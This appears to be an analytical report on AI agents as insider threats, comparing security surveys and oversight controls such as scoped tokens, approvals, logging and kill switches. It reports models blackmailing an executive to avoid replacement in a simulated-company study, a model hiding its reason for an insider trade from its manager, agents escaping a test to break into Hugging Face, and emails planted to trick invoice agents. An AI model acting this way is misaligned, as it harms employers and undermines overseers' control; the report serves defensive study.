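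In *The New Insider*, Sarig (2026) lists four assumptions that made human insiders manageable but don't hold for agents: each person has one identity, works at human speed, behaves predictably and faces personal consequences. On the last of these, supporters of the insider view can reply that motive was never essential. According to ISACA's *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, AI systems can cause catastrophes without a motive if they have excessive permissions and poor oversight. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an insider must have a motive, but it doesn't replace the fear of prison that deters an employee from, say, making a forbidden payment. With an agent, the company has to make the payment impossible, or at least hard to make. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsiders who might manipulate an agent, since nobody can deter the agent itself.

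The lack of a motive also changes an investigation. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model traded on an insider tip, despite having information that the company disapproved, and then hid its reason for the trade from its manager. An employee who did this would look plainly malicious, but Martin and Mercer say the model's behaviour can be explained without an intention to deceive, because its goal was to make money and the company's disapproval had no bearing on how it pursued that goal. An investigator would probably learn more from the model's instructions than from asking it why it acted as it did.

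*Many agents can share one flaw.* Suppose the manufacturer has 40 plants, each with a clerk who pays invoices, and a thief sends all of them the same email asking for $9,400. If each clerk independently has a 2% chance of believing it, the expected loss is

40 × 0.02 × $9,400 = $7,520

and the chance that five or more clerks pay is about one in a thousand. Now suppose that 40 copies of one agent do the work, and that there is a 2% chance that the email exploits a flaw they all share. The expected loss is still $7,520, but the company has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing $376,000. Real copies wouldn't fail in perfect unison, because they have different material in memory and their output varies. Their failures would still cluster much more than the clerks' would. The company may also not know how many agents it has. A speaker from the security training firm KnowBe4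 told SiliconANGLE (2026) that managers usually know when a new person joins the team, whereas one agent can start another.

*Companies can test agents again and again.* A company could easily send 3,000 deceptive emails overnight to a copy of its invoice agent, which no employer could do with a clerk. If the copy resisted all of them, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests) would put its failure rate below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to emails like the ones in the test, and a thief can write a different kind. An agent's context, the material it is working with, also changes with everything it reads, so passing a test doesn't protect it from emails it reads later. Mrityunjay Gautam of Instacart warns in Okta's article that nobody knows when an agent's context is being poisoned "and when it will become an insider threat".

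Companies can in principle switch an agent off in seconds, without a disciplinary hearing, but many aren't ready to do so. TechRepublic's *15 AI Security Lessons From Black Hat and Ai4 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of organisations in a Kiteworks survey lacked kill-switch capability. Kiteworks, which sells data security products, had predicted a figure near 60% for mid-2026.

*An agent's maker is a third party.* A supplier can update the model behind an agent and make the buyer's earlier tests out of date, while no outside firm can change how a human employee thinks. Security Magazine warns that buyers may have little insight into how a supplier built, tested or updated an agent. Companies usually manage suppliers and insiders separately, but Palo Alto Networks argues that agents have blurred the distinction. Some agents come without a supplier contract. Krebs on Security (2026) describes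 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, so an employee could install it without the company buying anything.

### Insider or vulnerable software

Some of these differences favour treating an agent as an insider and others as vulnerable software, meaning a program with flaws that an attacker can exploit. The choice affects who deals with an incident and what they do:

| | Agent as an insider | Agent as vulnerable software |
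|---|---|---|
| Differences in favour | It chooses its own steps within valid permissions, and one message can turn it harmful after it has passed every test | It has no fear of punishment, copies share flaws, the company can test and switch off copies, and the maker can change the model |
| Who takes charge | The insider-risk team | The software security team, with the maker |
| Main question after a bad payment | What was this agent doing, and who influenced it? | Which flaw allowed this, and which other agents have it? |
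| Usual remedy | Restrict or suspend this agent's access | Fix the flaw and test every copy again |

If the thief's email fools the agent at one plant, an insider team might suspend that agent and spend a week studying its logs while the other 39 keep making payments. A software team would more likely stop all 40 at once and ask the maker for a fix. But the maker may have no complete fix, because language models can't reliably tell instructions from other text, so someone would still have to watch the agents after they were restarted. The insider approach is therefore better suited to daily supervision, and the software approach to testing before deployment and repair after an incident.

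*Agents Are Insiders*, by the security vendor Northwave, rejects the comparison with traditional software but recommends sorting agent risks by the cause of failure, so that a company can respond differently to a planted email and a badly written goal. Sarig accepts that agents break the old assumptions about insiders but argues that the old defence still works: know who is inside, learn their normal behaviour, and stop harmful actions before they happen. Software teams also keep lists of the programs they run and block dangerous actions, so Sarig's argument supports treating agents as software as well as treating them as insiders.

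Ryan McCurdy of Liquibase puts less weight on whether agents count as insiders. He told Alger (2026), in *Could AI Agents Be the Next Insider Threat?*, that risk depends on the change made to a system, regardless of who or what makes it. He wants compromised and well-behaved agents to face the same controls. If every change to a supplier's bank details requires a phone call, the manufacturer can stop the thief without first deciding what kind of threat the agent is.

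### Ranking different kinds of insider

Even if agents are insiders, a company can still rank them against other insiders. Gurucul compared negligent, compromised and malicious insiders, and a pollster could add agents as a fourth kind. But if agents are insiders, a question that compares "agents" with "insiders" without saying who the insiders are is flawed, because some respondents would be comparing a part with the whole. Arkose avoided this problem by asking about "human employees".

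A team that deals with both human insiders and agents still needs to rank them, though supporters of a single programme might disagree. If the team has 1,000 hours a year for investigations, it has to divide them between alerts about clerks and alerts about agents. To do so sensibly, it needs an estimate of how much damage each group is likely to cause.

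## What recorded incidents show about agents and people

Opinion polls can't show how much damage agents and people cause, but some surveys also ask companies about incidents from the past year. In Trellix's survey, which makes the most direct comparison, companies attributed 72% of insider incidents to people and 28% to AI.

### Trellix's 95% and 28%

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة جديدة*, an independent research agency questioned 600 CISOs and other senior security executives in August and September 2026 for Trellix's study *Mind of the CISO: The New Insider*. The respondents all worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees.

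Help Net Security reports that 95% of the companies had an insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system in the previous 12 months. Among the 587 companies that had any insider incident, carelessness and accidents by employees and other trusted users accounted for 43% of incidents on average, deliberate abuse by the same group for 29%, and AI or autonomous systems for 28%.

The 95% is a share of companies and the 28% is a share of incidents. A company with twenty incidents belongs in the 95% if an agent played a part in just one of them. If every incident has the same chance p of involving an agent, independently of the others, then a company with n incidents has at least one such incident with probability

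1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.28 and n = 9, this comes to 95%, so nine incidents a year at each company would be enough to produce both of Trellix's figures. With 25 incidents a year, the result would be 95% even if agents were involved in only 11% of them. The 95% therefore depends heavily on how many incidents large companies have.

"Linked to" is also looser than "caused by". If the accounts manager carelessly gives the invoice agent access to a mailbox full of salary letters and the agent sends one to a supplier, a CISO could report the incident as linked to an agent and still count it among the 43% caused by careless people. Agents may therefore have been involved in more than 28% of incidents.

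The 28% also seems to be an average of the companies' percentages, in which a company with two incidents counts as much as one with a hundred. If agents caused one of two incidents at a small firm (50%) and six of a hundred at a large one (6%), the average share would be 28%, even though agents caused only seven of the 102 incidents, or 7%. If the large firm had the higher share, the average would be too low instead.

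Neither figure measures severity, because a duplicate payment and the loss of the whole customer database each count as one incident. With 28% of the incidents, agents would cause 54% of the losses if their average incident cost three times as much as a human one, and 11% if it cost a third as much. Trellix asked about losses. Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026) gives the average for the United Arab Emirates, and Asharq Al-Awsat gives $1.95 million for Saudi Arabia, but neither separates losses caused by people from those caused by AI.

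The two countries' incident shares also differ, with AI accounting for 29% of incidents in the Emirates and 20% in Saudi Arabia. But each country had only 40 respondents, so one company that blamed AI for all its incidents instead of none would raise the national average by 2.5 points, and four such companies could explain the whole gap.

CISOs may also find it hard to tell who or what caused an incident. In the same survey, 63% said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools, and 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. Logs that record agents' actions under employees' names would lower the 28% figure. A CISO who has read a lot about rogue agents may blame one too readily, which would raise it.

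### The cost of an insider incident

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) provides cost figures, which Trellix's results lack, but only for human insiders. The insider-risk vendor DTEX sponsored the study. Ponemon interviewed 8,750 IT and security practitioners at 354 organisations over two months ending in September 2025, according to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026).

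Ponemon divides incidents into negligence (53%), malice (27%) and credential theft (20%), with no category for agents. If the manufacturer's invoice agent paid the same bill twice, the company would have to report it as the manager's negligence or leave it out. The theft of the agent's bank token might not fit either, because Ponemon's definition of credential theft covers the credentials of "legitimate employees/users". The shares would add up to 100% however many incidents agents had caused, so they are not evidence that agents caused few.

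The averages for each organisation were:

| Type of incident | Incidents a year | Cost of each | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malicious insider | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Credential theft | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

An average malicious incident costs almost exactly as much as a careless one. Negligence is the most expensive category because it happens more than twice as often as either of the others. These figures don't support ranking threats by how frightening the culprit is. If an agent incident also cost about $750,000, a company could rank agents against people by counting incidents. Showing that agents do more damage with fewer incidents would require evidence that each one costs much more, which Ponemon's categories can't provide.

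Ponemon interviewed only organisations that had suffered at least one material event caused by an insider, so a typical company probably loses less than these totals. This selection may also explain why its incidents look so much worse than Trellix's. Ponemon's organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident and contained only 13% within 30 days. Trellix's CISOs reported taking about seven hours to detect an incident and another eight to respond. "Respond" may mean something short of containment, but such a large gap suggests that Trellix's respondents were counting many smaller events. The difference in yearly losses also suggests this, with $2.88 million for Trellix's respondents in the Emirates and $19.5 million overall for Ponemon's organisations.

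### From 47% to 95%

Other surveys record only whether a company has had an incident with an agent. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of respondents reported at least one in the past year. The Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security standards and training, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, according to its *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

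Token Security's *65 percent of enterprises have already experienced AI agent security incidents* describes an incident "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow", so the question behind that figure seems to have covered more than agents. For example, a program that copies files every night might count as an autonomous workflow, although it has no language model and makes no plans.

In this survey, the most common consequence of an incident was data exposure, at 61%, followed by operational disruption at 43% and financial loss at 35%. If these are shares of the respondents who had an incident, about 40% of the full sample had data exposed and 23% lost money. The Alliance adds that no respondent reported "zero material business impact". At least one of the roughly 270 organisations that had incidents probably caught one in time, so respondents may have used the word "incident" only for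 events that did harm, or may have had no way to report a harmless one on the questionnaire.

The same body announced a different result within the same week. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, in a survey for Zenity, another vendor of security for AI. Three more surveys by vendors widen the range:

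| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
| Gurucul | Confirmed or suspected AI-related insider incidents | 54% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | A security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |
| AvePoint | An AI agent-related breach | 88% |
| Trellix | An insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system | 95% |

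Differences in wording don't fully explain the spread. A breach is usually more serious than an incident, yet AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) reports a much higher figure than either of the Alliance's surveys. Gurucul (2026) counted suspected as well as confirmed incidents, yet its figure was only 54%. Company size probably matters too, since a large company has more incidents, so one of them is more likely to involve an agent. Trellix surveyed only companies with more than 1,000 employees, while the Alliance's 418 respondents came from organisations of various sizes.

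Gurucul and Trellix also asked about insider incidents of any kind. Gurucul found that 90% of organisations had one in the past 12 months, so at least 36% had an insider incident without knowing or suspecting that AI was involved. In Trellix's survey, about 98% had an insider incident and 95% had one linked to an agent or autonomous system, leaving only 3% with no incident of that kind among those affected. Gurucul published its results in March 2026, several months before Trellix began its survey, and companies have deployed more agents since. That is unlikely to explain a 33-point gap, so at least one of the surveys is probably wrong about how common AI-linked incidents are.

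### Verizon's investigated breaches

Investigators' case files can be used to check what companies report about themselves. Verizon compiles its annual study from data supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, law enforcement agencies and cyber insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, mainly from the year to 31 October 2025.

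Verizon's rules for classifying breaches have no category for agents either. Internal actors are full-time employees, independent contractors, interns and other staff. External actors come from outside the organisation and its partners, and the category also includes acts of God and random chance. If the invoice agent sent the customer list to a stranger, an investigator might record an error by whoever set it up, and a reader of Verizon's totals couldn't then tell the agent's mistake from a clerk's.

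The files are still useful for checking what Trellix and Ponemon say about people. Verizon counts 1,750 breaches in which an employee or other insider made an error and 766 in which someone misused access. Stolen passwords don't enter into it, because Verizon treats the thief as an outsider. If one also leaves out Ponemon's credential thefts and Trellix's AI incidents, the three sources divide the remaining incidents in much the same way:

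| Source | Careless or accidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Trellix | 60% | 40% |
| Ponemon | 66% | 34% |
| Verizon | 70% | 30% |

The three sources collected their data in very different ways, so their agreement makes Trellix's split between careless and malicious people more credible. It does not help confirm the 28% figure for AI.

Verizon's 30% also includes many cases that few people would call malicious. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. If that share held for all 766, counting those cases as careless would raise the careless share to about 88%.

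AI appears in Verizon's study mainly as something that people use. Unauthorised use of AI services was the third most common non-malicious insider action detected by software that watches for sensitive data leaving a company. Its share was four times as high as the year before, and employees most often uploaded source code. The study also examines 793 people whom Anthropic caught using its Claude models for malicious hacking. They were outside attackers, and fewer than 1% of them reached Anthropic's high or critical risk levels.

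Agents may still have done harm. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) states that the data predate the latest advances in AI models, and the study itself refers to a "potential agentic AI future". Trellix's respondents described a period that began around the time Verizon's ended.

### The number of agents

Even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't show whether an agent is more dangerous than an employee. For that, one also needs to know how many agents and employees there are. Take an invented company with 10,000 employees and 100 insider incidents a year, which divide as Trellix's average does. People cause 72 of them, or 7.2 for every 1,000 employees. The rate for agents depends on how many the company runs:

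| Agents at the company | Incidents per 1,000 agents | Compared with an employee |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56 | About eight times as incident-prone |
| 3,889 | 7.2 | Equally incident-prone |
| 50,000 | 0.56 | About a thirteenth as incident-prone |

These numbers are only illustrative, but without the missing figure, agents could be far more dangerous than employees or far safer, and the 28% would be the same. Someone who cites it to show that people remain the greater threat is right about total incidents but may be wrong about the threat from each agent.

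Most companies would struggle to say how many agents they have. In the Alliance's survey for Token Security, 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so a company's list may also include some that nobody uses. Companies would also have to agree on what to count. Forty copies of the invoice agent could count as one agent or forty, which would change its incident rate by a factor of forty.

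If the manufacturer is considering replacing a clerk with an agent, it should compare incidents per invoice rather than per agent or employee. In the example with 500 agents, each agent causes eight times as many incidents as an employee. But if each agent also did twenty times as much work, it would cause fewer than half as many incidents per task. For a security team with a fixed budget, the total number of incidents is more useful than either rate, because the team has to deal with all of them.

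### Blackmail in a simulated company

Surveys that count incidents rarely explain why an agent did harm. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, tested whether a model might harm its employer on purpose. The researchers placed sixteen models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them send emails without approval.

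In the best-known scenario, an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had a different goal. The model read about the plan and the executive's affair in the company's email. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Trellix's 29% for deliberate abuse by people. Trellix's figure is a share of incidents that happened in companies, while the 96% is the share of runs in which a model attempted blackmail in a scenario that researchers had designed to tempt it. Estimating a company's risk would require multiplying that rate by the chance that a task puts an agent in such a situation. If that happened in one task in a million, a model with a 96% rate would attempt blackmail about once in a million tasks. Nobody put human employees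 through the same scenario either, so the experiment can't rank models against people.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had left the models few other ways to reach their goals and had put the incriminating facts where the models were very likely to notice them. They also knew of no such behaviour in real use. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that laboratory tests may understate what a model would do in real use, but a model's written remarks are uncertain evidence of what drives its behaviour. The models are also more than a year old, and their rates aren't a reliable substitute for those of the agents that companies use today.

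### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

In 2026, agents caused harm outside the laboratory, and two cases became widely known. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. According to Help Net Security, no personal medical information is believed to have been exposed. The known harm is therefore a loss of confidentiality for government files, which is serious for the agency but much less serious than a leak of patients' records.

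The second case did more damage. Help Net Security reports that in July, agents escaped from a test with weakened safeguards and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that OpenAI said its models were responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked.

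That finding fits the misaligned invoice agent better than it fits a disgruntled employee. The agents had a task, and attacking another company became a way to carry it out. The case also complicates any count of incidents, because it would appear in a survey as one incident even though 700 agents took part. That many employees would be very unlikely to join the same break-in.

The agents were outsiders to both victims, because they had no authorised access to the Medicare files or to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was in a different position, because it was running agents that had gone beyond the test it had set them. If Trellix had surveyed OpenAI and Hugging Face, OpenAI's CISO could reasonably have reported an insider incident linked to agents, while Hugging Face's CISO would have reported the same event as an external attack.

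The two cases show that agents can do real harm outside the laboratory by going beyond their tasks. They are weaker evidence about agents in an ordinary accounts department. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its test, which a company wouldn't normally do with an agent that pays its bills. Cases like these are also more likely to become public, because an outside victim has reason to complain, whereas a company whose own agent pays a bill twice can correct the mistake and tell nobody.

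People still feature in some of the largest losses commentators associate with AI. Asharq Al-Awsat introduces Trellix's study with a fraud at an Italian bank that cost $108 million. Outsiders used AI to break into messaging channels and to fake the voices of executives at the bank and its law firm in calls. The newspaper presents the fraud as a sign of how insider threats are changing, but its account doesn't include any AI agent belonging to the bank. Verizon would attribute the loss to the outsiders, while DTEX could count it as an insider loss under its category of "outsmarted employees".

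## How companies are changing oversight and risk management

A company can limit what its agents do without first settling whether agents or employees cause more harm. Most of the changes adapt controls that companies already use on staff and ordinary software: separate identities, human approval, logs, behaviour monitoring and a way to withdraw access. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security chiefs who want to stop agents with too much access from causing harm. As the title suggests, they also want to keep the agents useful, so how much a control reduces an agent's usefulness matters as much as the harm it prevents.

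### Keys that expire

An agent with its own identity has a named owner and, like an employee, an entry in the company's directory. To act, the agent requests a token from a central service. The service checks the agent's identity and what the company's rules allow, then issues a token that permits one kind of action for a few minutes. The accounting system or the bank refuses anything the token doesn't cover. Microsoft introduced a product for this, Entra Agent ID, in July 2025. According to Jackson (2026), in *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds*, the product gives each agent a unique identifier and lets a company limit the agent's access to what its task requires.

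This control works best against stolen credentials. The invoice agent's current bank token works until somebody cancels it, so a thief who finds it in an old configuration file can use it months later. A token that expires after 15 minutes would no longer work by then, but a thief who stole a fresh one and sent a $9,400 payment every ten seconds could still take $846,000 before it expired. The company would gain more by limiting what each token can do. If each token allows only one payment, for one invoice, to the bank account on file, a thief can do little with it except pay the supplier.

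Even with a narrow token, an attacker could plant an email that leads the agent to change the supplier's account on file to the attacker's, and the token would then allow payments to that account. The company could prevent this by removing the agent's permission to edit supplier records, but a person would then have to enter every genuine change. The token service would also let the agent pay the same bill twice under two reference numbers.

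The main drawback is the number of identities to manage. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 security leaders, reports 109 machine identities for every human one and forecasts 85% growth in the number of agents this year. At that ratio, a manufacturer with 1,000 employees would have 109,000 machine identities. Jones (2026), in *Security teams increasingly outflanked by AI agents*, reports a warning that such identities are outgrowing the systems companies use to track them. The token service can also fail, which would stop all payments.

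Many companies still use simpler methods to authenticate agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 for Strata, which sells identity software. It found that 44% used or planned to use static API keys for their agents, and 43% usernames and passwords. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives completed in June, found that 21% of organisations rely on shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. A quarter of the executives treat agents exactly as they treat human identities.

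DigiCert's figures look much better. The company, which sells digital certificates, commissioned Propeller Insights to survey 1,001 IT and security decision-makers in the United States, Britain and Australia in May 2026. Nearly half said their organisations had given unique identities to all their agents, and four in ten said they had given them to "at least some" (DigiCert, 2026). The second group must be additional companies that have identified only some of their agents, because DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook* (2026) gives a total of nearly 90%.

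DigiCert's result is compatible with the weaker results. An agent can have its own identity and still log in with a password that never changes. Respondents who answered for "all agents" may also have counted only the agents they knew about. 64% of DigiCert's respondents had inventoried their AI systems, and 47% of the executives Okta surveyed were confident that they could identify every agent in their organisation.

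### The approver's two hundredth invoice

With an approval step, the software around an agent holds certain requests until a person has reviewed them. This makes the most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and emails to outsiders.

The manufacturer already requires approval for bills above $10,000. This rule misses the $9,400 theft because it is based on the amount, and the warning sign is the new bank account. If the company instead held every payment to new or changed bank details until the approver had phoned the supplier on a number already on file, the theft would probably fail. A separate rule that added up recent payments to each supplier would catch the agent that splits a $28,000 invoice into three.

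Approval would do little to prevent a duplicate payment, since the supplier is real, the account is right and the amount is plausible. It would not stop payments to the clerk's secret company if the clerk were the approver. An approver who reads only the agent's summary of an invoice may also be relying on a false summary.

If the agent handles 200 invoices a day and a careful check takes two minutes, checking all of them would take six hours and forty minutes, most of the working day the agent was supposed to save. If only three a day involve new bank details, and each takes ten minutes including the phone call, checking only those would take half an hour.

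Checking everything would also make each check worse. If one invoice in 2,000 is fraudulent, the approver sees a fraudulent one only once every ten working days. People in this position tend to stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. The nearest survey evidence comes from Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), for which Oxford Economics surveyed 650 CISOs. 98% named a high volume of alerts as a source of stress in their security teams, and 65% saw moderate or significant burnout among their staff. Those teams were sorting alerts, not approving payments, but both jobs involve looking for a rare bad case among many harmless ones.

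Security chiefs in Splunk's survey ranked a lack of human oversight as their second-greatest concern about agents, behind the effects of false output, according to the trade news site Channel Dive. Yet the survey on which Illumio commented found that many companies now let AI act where they used to require approval. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) describes agents that modify records, create accounts and push code before any human reviews their actions.

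### Logs with an owner's name

Besides the account and the time, a useful log entry for an agent identifies the agent, its task, the person who assigned the task, and the owner responsible for the agent. It also lists what the agent had just read.

With such a log, an investigator could trace the $9,400 payment back to the change of bank details, and then to the thief's email. They could then search for other suppliers whose details changed after an email from the same sender, and perhaps recall those payments in time. The log wouldn't stop the original payment, but it might deter the clerk with the secret company, because his instruction to the agent would appear under his name.

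Logs can't fully explain an agent's behaviour. An entry may show that the agent read an email and then changed a record without proving that the email caused the change. If the agent starts a second agent, the trail ends unless the new agent's entries carry the same task number. Better logs also require changes to every system the agent uses. They create a store of sensitive material too, because a record of everything the agent read will include copies of suppliers' letters and anything else in the mailbox.

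Surveys disagree about how many companies can trace what their agents do:

| Survey | What respondents could do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DigiCert | Fully trace AI decisions to the models and source data behind them | 53% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | Reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all environments | 28% |
| Arkose Labs | Feel very confident of proving that an agent was involved in an incident | 26% |

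These are different abilities. The manufacturer might know which model read an invoice and which purchase order it used, which would satisfy DigiCert's description, but still not know who told the agent to pay. Under the Alliance's phrase "across all environments", a company with even one untraceable system would have to answer no. Arkose's figure counts only respondents who were very confident. The 53% therefore doesn't show that half of companies could find out who was responsible for a bad payment.

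### Watching agents the way companies watch staff

Behaviour analytics software records which systems an account normally opens, when, and how much data it moves, and raises an alert when the account departs from that pattern. Vendors first sold it for detecting misuse by employees and the use of stolen passwords. Jackson reports that Exabeam added a version for agents to its main product in early 2026. Steve Wilson, the company's chief AI officer, argues in Computer Weekly's *Exabeam* that security teams should treat agents less like traditional software and more like insider threats.

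The manufacturer's monitoring software would flag the invoice agent if it read 40,000 messages in an afternoon or sent 360 payments in an hour. It would probably miss a single payment of $9,400 to a thief, because the agent makes payments of that size every day. If the supplier updates the underlying model overnight, the agent may start working in a different order, and the software may flag every step even though nothing is wrong.

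False alarms are the biggest drawback. Suppose the manufacturer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful, and the software flags 90% of harmful actions and only 0.1% of harmless ones. It would produce about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every eleven days, so an analyst would check about 110 false alarms for each real one. Security MEA reports that 66% of organisations in Gurucul's survey struggled with the accuracy of detection, although a third ran five or more insider-risk tools.

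Wilson warns that using AI to police AI agents may be impractical. Exabeam does sell AI agents that investigate alerts, and he says they let analysts work three to five times faster. This is consistent with his warning if an analyst still makes the decision.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour monitoring helps against human insiders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*, 71% of organisations in the DTEX and Ponemon study called behavioural analysis important or essential, and the average time to contain an insider incident fell from 86 days to 67. The article attributes the drop partly to monitoring. However, the study had no category for incidents caused by agents, and other changes over the same period could have shortened the response.

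Privacy law limits how closely a company may monitor its employees. Help Net Security reports that privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detecting insider incidents in Trellix's survey, named by 46% of CISOs. The problem is worst when an agent works under an employee's account. A baseline for the accounts manager's login would mix the agent's activity with the manager's own emails and working hours, so the company couldn't study the agent without also collecting the manager's data.

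Giving the agent a separate identity would largely solve this, because the manufacturer could record everything the agent does without recording when the manager logs in on a Sunday. The agent's inputs would still contain personal information about suppliers and staff, so the manufacturer would have to decide how long to keep those inputs and who may read them.

### Turning the agent off

Revoking an agent's access can be difficult because the agent may have several accounts and tokens. If an administrator disables only an invoice agent's service account, the agent can still move money with its bank token. A complete procedure would revoke both, end the agent's access to the manager's mailbox, stop the running program, recall queued payments and shut down any other agents the agent had started. The company would then rehearse the procedure before an incident to check that it covers all of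 the agent's access.

If a compromised agent sent a $9,400 payment every ten seconds, a five-minute response would let through $282,000 and a four-hour response about $13.5 million. A limit on payments per hour would help more than an administrator who responds faster. Revoking the agent's access would not help with a single theft that nobody had noticed. It also stops legitimate payments, so the manufacturer needs clerks who can take over the work.

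Okta asked companies how quickly they could revoke an agent's access in a breach. 26% said within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% said they couldn't identify or stop a rogue agent at all. Okta also grouped companies by how mature they considered their own management of agents. Half of the "advanced" companies could revoke access within minutes, and 18% of the "reactive" ones couldn't stop a rogue agent.

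Okta presents this as evidence that maturity makes companies safer. But its definition of "advanced" includes "automated, real-time access controls", so companies that could revoke access quickly were already more likely to be in that group. Half of these companies couldn't revoke access within minutes, which is more surprising. Some respondents may have overstated their controls.

DigiCert reports that 86% of organisations have a formal or informal process for revoking access or trust when AI systems are compromised. That seems to contradict Keyfactor, which found that just 28% of security professionals believed they could prevent a rogue agent from causing damage. It also seems to contradict the Kiteworks survey in which 79% of organisations had no kill switch. The wording explains most of the conflict:

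- DigiCert counted informal processes. An administrator who knows which colleague to phone might qualify, even if the company has no technical means of stopping an agent at once.
- DigiCert asked about AI systems in general, which include chatbots that can't make payments.
- Keyfactor asked about preventing damage. A company that cancels the agent's token after the first false payment has a working process and has still lost $9,400.

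Keyfactor surveyed only large companies, while DigiCert surveyed organisations of various sizes at least three months later. Neither they nor Okta report how many organisations have tested their process.

### Expecting an incident and spending 6%

Arkose's survey has the widest gap between what respondents expect and what their organisations do. Of the respondents, 97% expected a material incident driven by AI agents within a year, and 49% expected one within six months. Yet their organisations spent an average of about 6% of their security budgets on agent risk, and 57% had no formal governance controls for agents.

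The gap is smaller than it looks because Arkose Labs defined a material incident broadly. The definition included financial loss, customer impact, operational disruption and regulatory exposure, whether caused by the company's own agents or by outsiders' agents. A respondent who expected criminals to use an agent to test stolen passwords on customer accounts would be among the 97%. That company might sensibly spend money on protecting customer logins and nothing on securing its invoice agent.

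Six percent of the budget may not be too little, either. Verizon attributed 12% of breaches to insiders, and Trellix's respondents attributed 28% of insider incidents to AI. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 3.4% for agents' share of the damage. This estimate mixes breaches with lesser incidents and ignores severity, outsiders who attack through agents, and the growth in agents since Verizon's data ended. It shows only that a small share of the budget isn't by itself a sign of neglect. Spending on logs or identity software may also protect a company against agents without being counted as spending on agent risk, and 10% of organisations didn't track that risk separately.

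On governance, the surveys agree more than their headlines suggest:

| Survey | What organisations had | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arkose Labs | Some formal governance controls for AI agents | 43% |
| Keyfactor | Governance frameworks for AI-based vulnerabilities | 50% |
| DigiCert | A formal AI governance programme | 50% |

Arkose's figure is 100% minus the 57% with no controls. If the samples of 300 and 450 were random, the margin of error on the seven-point gap between Arkose and Keyfactor would be slightly more than seven points, so the two results could reflect the same true share. The questions also get broader down the table, from agents to AI in general, and it is easier to answer yes to a broader question.

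A company can have a framework without effective controls. Half of Keyfactor's respondents had frameworks, but only 28% thought they could prevent damage, so at least 22% of all respondents had a framework and lacked that confidence. For example, a policy may require every agent to have an owner, but no one may check whether an agent that processes invoices has one.

In Arkose's survey, 88% of respondents expected their organisation to have a defined or advanced framework within three years. For that to happen, most of the organisations with no controls today would have to build one. Such forecasts are easy to make, and these respondents had another reason to be cautious, since 76% said that their top executives were not deeply involved in decisions about agent security or didn't understand the risks well.

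### Who answers for the invoice agent

Someone has to decide what an AI agent may do, read its alerts and shut it down when the company no longer needs it. When Arkose asked who owned agent risk from day to day, 44.7% of organisations named the security team, 34.7% said several teams shared it, and 20.3% named the chief information officer or AI leadership. Only one respondent in 300 (0.3%) named a business unit.

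This division makes sense for technical controls, but it leaves out the people who know what the agent is for. The manufacturer's security team can see that the agent paid a supplier, but only the accounts department knows whether the goods arrived. A workable arrangement would make the accounts manager responsible for the agent's tasks and permissions, make the security team responsible for monitoring it and revoking its access, and include a rule for reassigning the agent when the manager leaves. Okta found that 20% of organisations instead let the team that deployed an agent manage it ad hoc, which puts the right people in charge but gives them no common rules.

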